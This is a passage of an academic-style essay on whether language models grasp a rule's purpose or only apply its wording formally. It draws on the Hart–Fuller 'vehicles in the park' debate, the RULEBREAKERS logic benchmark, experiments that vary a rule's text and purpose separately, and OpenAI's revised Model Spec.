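Chakrabarti and colleagues say their training teaches a model to interpret policies instead of memorising them. The experiments with opposed policies support part of this claim, because a guard that gets both sides of a pair right must be responding to the text. But the imaginary executor at the refund desk, which only applied formal rules, also changed its verdicts when the text changed.

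The way Song and colleagues produced their labels makes the formal reading more plausible. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting. A short program for each policy then computed the verdict from those facts. The program didn't use the policy's English text, but its verdicts served as the correct answers. A guard that learned to reproduce them might compute its own verdicts in a similar way. If so, the training improved a procedure without adding a different kind of understanding.

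However, the guard has to work out from an English sentence which facts matter and find those facts in a new image, and the program can do neither. CoPE similarly has to decide whether a post in slang it has never seen amounts to a call for violence. Nobody wrote a rule that settles this, and the model can do it only because it learned a good deal about how people use such words. Like translating "happy" into the language of digits, this takes some command of the words' inferential roles.

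The choice of policies also limits what CoPE's results can show. Chakrabarti and colleagues required policies clear enough for independent readers to reach the same verdict, and avoided any that depended on an author's intentions or on whether a claim was true. This was sensible, because a vague policy would have let the model fall back on its prior, but it left out cases in which a reader has to consider what a rule is for.

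## Cases that the wording of a rule does not settle

CoPE's developers could leave unclear policies out of their training data, but a court or a refund desk must handle whatever case comes up. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart of Oxford and Lon Fuller of Harvard disagreed about how people apply rules to unclear cases. Most of their debate was about law and morality, but its best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park.

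### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958) thought a rule banning vehicles from a public park plainly kept out cars. Roller skates, bicycles and toy cars are harder to classify, because they resemble a car in some ways and not in others. He therefore distinguished a word's "core of settled meaning" from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He argued that a judge can't deduce a verdict on roller skates from the rule alone, because the deduction also needs a premise about whether they are vehicles.

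A judge applying a ban on vehicles could define a vehicle as anything that travels on land, carries a person and moves under its own power. That definition would ban a child's electric car and allow bicycles. Hart thought this approach only looks more logical than asking what the rule is for, because the judge chooses an interpretation either way.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that even the core cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose residents want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet it is far from clear that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller thought cars seem like easy cases only because we already see that a noisy car has to stay out, whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or safety.

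Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the truck an unfortunate example because a truck fixed to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's examples, a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger whose train is late nods off sitting upright at three in the morning. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept in the station, but the law was presumably aimed at people like the other man.

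Schauer also argues that Fuller's examples work only if words have some meaning apart from the purpose of the rule. The truck is puzzling because it is a vehicle, whereas nobody would ask whether a memorial bed of poppies breaks the rule about vehicles.

This seems right, and it shows that a case can be open in two ways. The wording may give no clear answer, as with roller skates, or it may give a clear answer that seems wrong, as with the sleeping passenger, and then someone has to decide whether to accept it. Lawyers still disagree about how much purpose should count. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agreed with Hart before reading Schauer's essay, as most legal theorists seem to, but agreed with Fuller after finishing it.

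### Purposes as further premises

Cases that a rule's wording leaves open are the strongest reason to think that formally manipulating the text is not enough to follow the rule. In the statute about rolangs, the text and one fact about Alexis settled the verdict, but nothing in the park rule settles whether roller skates are allowed. Unlike Searle's argument, this one predicts a difference in behaviour. A system that has only the text and some rules of inference will give no verdict on the skates and a bad one on the truck.

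A defender of the formal view can answer that the text was never meant to be the only premise. The proof about the shoe refund also needed facts about the shoes. Here the purpose of the rule can be a premise too:

1. The rule bars a thing if and only if it is a vehicle and letting it in would disturb the quiet or endanger people.
2. The memorial truck is a vehicle.
3. Letting it in would neither disturb the quiet nor endanger anyone.
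4. So the rule does not bar the truck.

The last step depends only on the form of the other three, and the same first premise excludes ordinary cars. Hart's remark about logic supports the defender, because he adds that logic does tell us what follows once we have interpreted a term.

However, the first line replaces the original rule instead of adding to it. In standard logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion. If no vehicle may enter and the truck is a vehicle, the truck may not enter, whatever premises we add about quiet and safety. The defender therefore has to rewrite the rule or use a system in which rules hold by default and other considerations can override them. AI researchers have built such systems, which are as formal as standard logic.

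Explaining where the premises come from is harder. An ambulance with its siren on disturbs the quiet and may endanger people, so the first premise would exclude it even if someone in the park had collapsed. We could add an exception for emergencies, but "emergency" has its own penumbra of unclear cases. Hart pointed out that nature and human invention keep producing new variants, so nobody can list every case in advance.

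Cases that a rule's wording does not settle show that applying the rule takes more than its wording and logic. A formal system might still settle them if it had enough background knowledge and a way to find the relevant part. People manage without a complete list of background premises, and nobody has to write the premises by hand if a system can learn them from text. The cases also don't show that the system's words must be grounded, since someone who has never heard an engine can learn by reading that engines are noisy.

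### A valid form and an absurd conclusion

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, tested whether models use background knowledge when a valid form of argument leads somewhere absurd. One of their examples is:

- Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden.
- Anne is not in Sweden.
- Therefore, Anne is in Stockholm.

The form, "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", is valid. But in earlier experiments with similar examples, people usually rejected the conclusion if they knew that Stockholm is in Sweden.

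Adding "Stockholm is in Sweden" as a premise reveals that the premises contradict each other. The conclusion still follows, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A formal reasoner would also need an instruction not to draw conclusions from conflicting premises.

Chan and colleagues generated 25,600 arguments from templates about cities and countries, or about things and their categories, such as trumpets and brass instruments. Half were "rulebreakers" like the one about Stockholm. The other half had the same form but used a different country or category, such as Germany instead of Sweden, so that the conclusion was acceptable. As in the test with opposed image policies, a model got credit only if it was right about both arguments in a pair.

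Llama-3-8B did best, getting 61 per cent of pairs right, ahead of the much larger Llama-3-70B with 50 per cent. Gemma-2-27B, GPT-4o and Phi-3-mini over-applied the form most. Gemma and GPT-4o accepted every acceptable conclusion but also most of the absurd ones, and Gemma got only 7 per cent of pairs right. Ignorance of geography doesn't explain these errors, because Chan and colleagues removed every city that any model failed to place in the right country.

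In the experiments with redefined words, the models often followed a word's usual meaning instead of the stated rule. Here they made the opposite mistake and followed the form despite what they knew. The six open models were, on average, less confident when they accepted an absurd conclusion than when they accepted a reasonable one, so the contradiction had some effect.

Some of these answers are defensible, though. One of the five question wordings asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, and a logician would say they do. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. All seven models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

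### Varying the text and the purpose

The argument about Anne involves no purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied rules that do have one, using 13 models in five experiments. One rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean, and four kinds of visitor test it:

| Visitor | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
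| Wears dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Wears brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Is barefoot, with very dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Is barefoot, with clean feet | No | No |

Since all four combinations occur, the researchers could measure the effects of text and purpose separately. The other rules were about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had broken the rule. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, and each did the task 240 times.

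The original scenarios came from a 2023 study and were online, so the models could have memorised people's answers to them. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set after the cutoff date of the models' training data. For example, a naughty pet monkey in the restaurant became a squawking parrot.

Text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of all four models, in both the old and new scenarios. Violating a rule's text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old set and 2.78 in the new one. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old set and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new one. Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference between the sets. They concluded that people and models had both responded to some subtle feature the researchers had missed when writing the scenarios.

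The models' handling of the new scenarios is good evidence that they had learned something more general, because memorised answers can't explain it. The shared shift away from the text is weaker evidence, because the shift among people was small and only just statistically significant.

The second experiment used four newer, mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Text and purpose still affected every model's ratings. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.77.

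These correlations are less impressive than they look, because text and purpose agree in half of the cases. Suppose breaking the text adds 3 points to people's ratings and defeating the purpose adds 2. With equal numbers of all four kinds of case, a responder that ignored purpose completely would still have a correlation with people of

3 / √(3² + 2²) ≈ 0.83.

The separate effect of purpose is therefore much better evidence than the correlation that the models took purpose into account.

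### Where models and people differed

The models' answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. Nunes and colleagues had tried to match people's spread by adjusting each model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next token. In open cases, disagreement among people is a sign that the case is contested, so a court that asked one model the same question 240 times might not discover that it is.

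Time pressure also affected people and models differently. In the 2023 study, people who had to answer within 4 seconds relied more on purpose, and people who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on the text. Nunes and colleagues told the models about these limits, but the models gave one-token answers and did the same amount of processing either way. The limits did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Claude 3 Opus partly matched the human pattern. When only the text was broken, it found a violation 89 per cent of the time if told to hurry and 98 per cent if told to reflect. When only the purpose was defeated, it also found more violations if told to reflect (24 per cent, up from 18), whereas people found fewer when they had more time.

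Nunes and colleagues argue that a competent model should ignore a time limit that doesn't affect it, even though this makes its answers less like people's. That is a good reason not to measure competence by similarity to people. But in a follow-up, all four newer models reacted to the limits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reacted as people do, which could be a sign of memorisation.

The last experiment varied how much five recent models reasoned before answering. This made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight when it reasoned more, and GPT-OSS 120B found more violations at its lowest reasoning setting. Nunes and colleagues take the general stability as a sign that the models apply rules fluently, as people do, but a fixed habit would be just as stable. In a small sample, the models' written reasoning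 was mostly about the rule's text, even when only its purpose had been defeated, and rarely mentioned what the rule was for.

### Agreement with people and the grasp of a purpose

To agree with people about the parrot, a model has to connect squawking with the reason for banning dogs, although the rule doesn't mention birds. Defenders of the formal view have to add this kind of background knowledge as premises, and the models evidently had it. On the community view that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, such agreement is also part of what entitles us to say that someone has grasped a rule.

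But the scenarios stated each rule's purpose, so the models didn't have to work it out. The clerk at the refund desk, faced with two requests for $300, has to know or infer why the shop wants a supervisor to check large refunds. The experiments don't show whether a model could do that.

Nunes and colleagues also varied the cases while keeping each rule's purpose the same. In one case, a blind man brings a well-trained guide dog into the restaurant. A model may find no violation because the dog causes no disturbance, or because the model has learned that restaurants usually admit guide dogs. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by changing only the rule's stated purpose. If the restaurant bans dogs to protect customers with allergies, a quiet guide dog defeats that purpose as much as a noisy one does, so a model that uses the stated purpose should be more likely to find a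 violation.

A model's disagreement with people is also weak evidence that it has failed to grasp a rule's purpose. A strict judge may understand why the station bans sleeping and still fine the passenger, because she thinks the legislature should correct its own mistakes. She and someone who never considered the purpose would both answer yes to "Did he break the rule?" Asking separately whether he did what the rule was meant to prevent would help tell them apart.

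As with the opposed policies, though, even a model that passed all these tests might be combining text and purpose by a formal procedure.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

Developers have to decide what their models should do when a rule's wording does not settle a case. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

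Passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warn that a model will fail in cases its instructions didn't anticipate if it follows them only literally, but that if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, it replaces that person's judgement with its own. Hart said that in applying a rule, someone must take responsibility for deciding whether its words cover the case. The Spec leaves much of that responsibility with people. If a user asks a model to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't act as if she had already changed her mind. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and to the Spec itself.

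According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also tells models to ask for clarification when they need it and not to get around a prohibition indirectly. A model at the refund desk should therefore probably ask a supervisor about the two $300 requests, as the clerk does.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model can't learn from them how to handle difficult cases. Dirty boots on a clean floor would be such an example, because the visitor violates the rule's wording and also defeats its purpose. A model would learn more from the case of the brand-new shoes.
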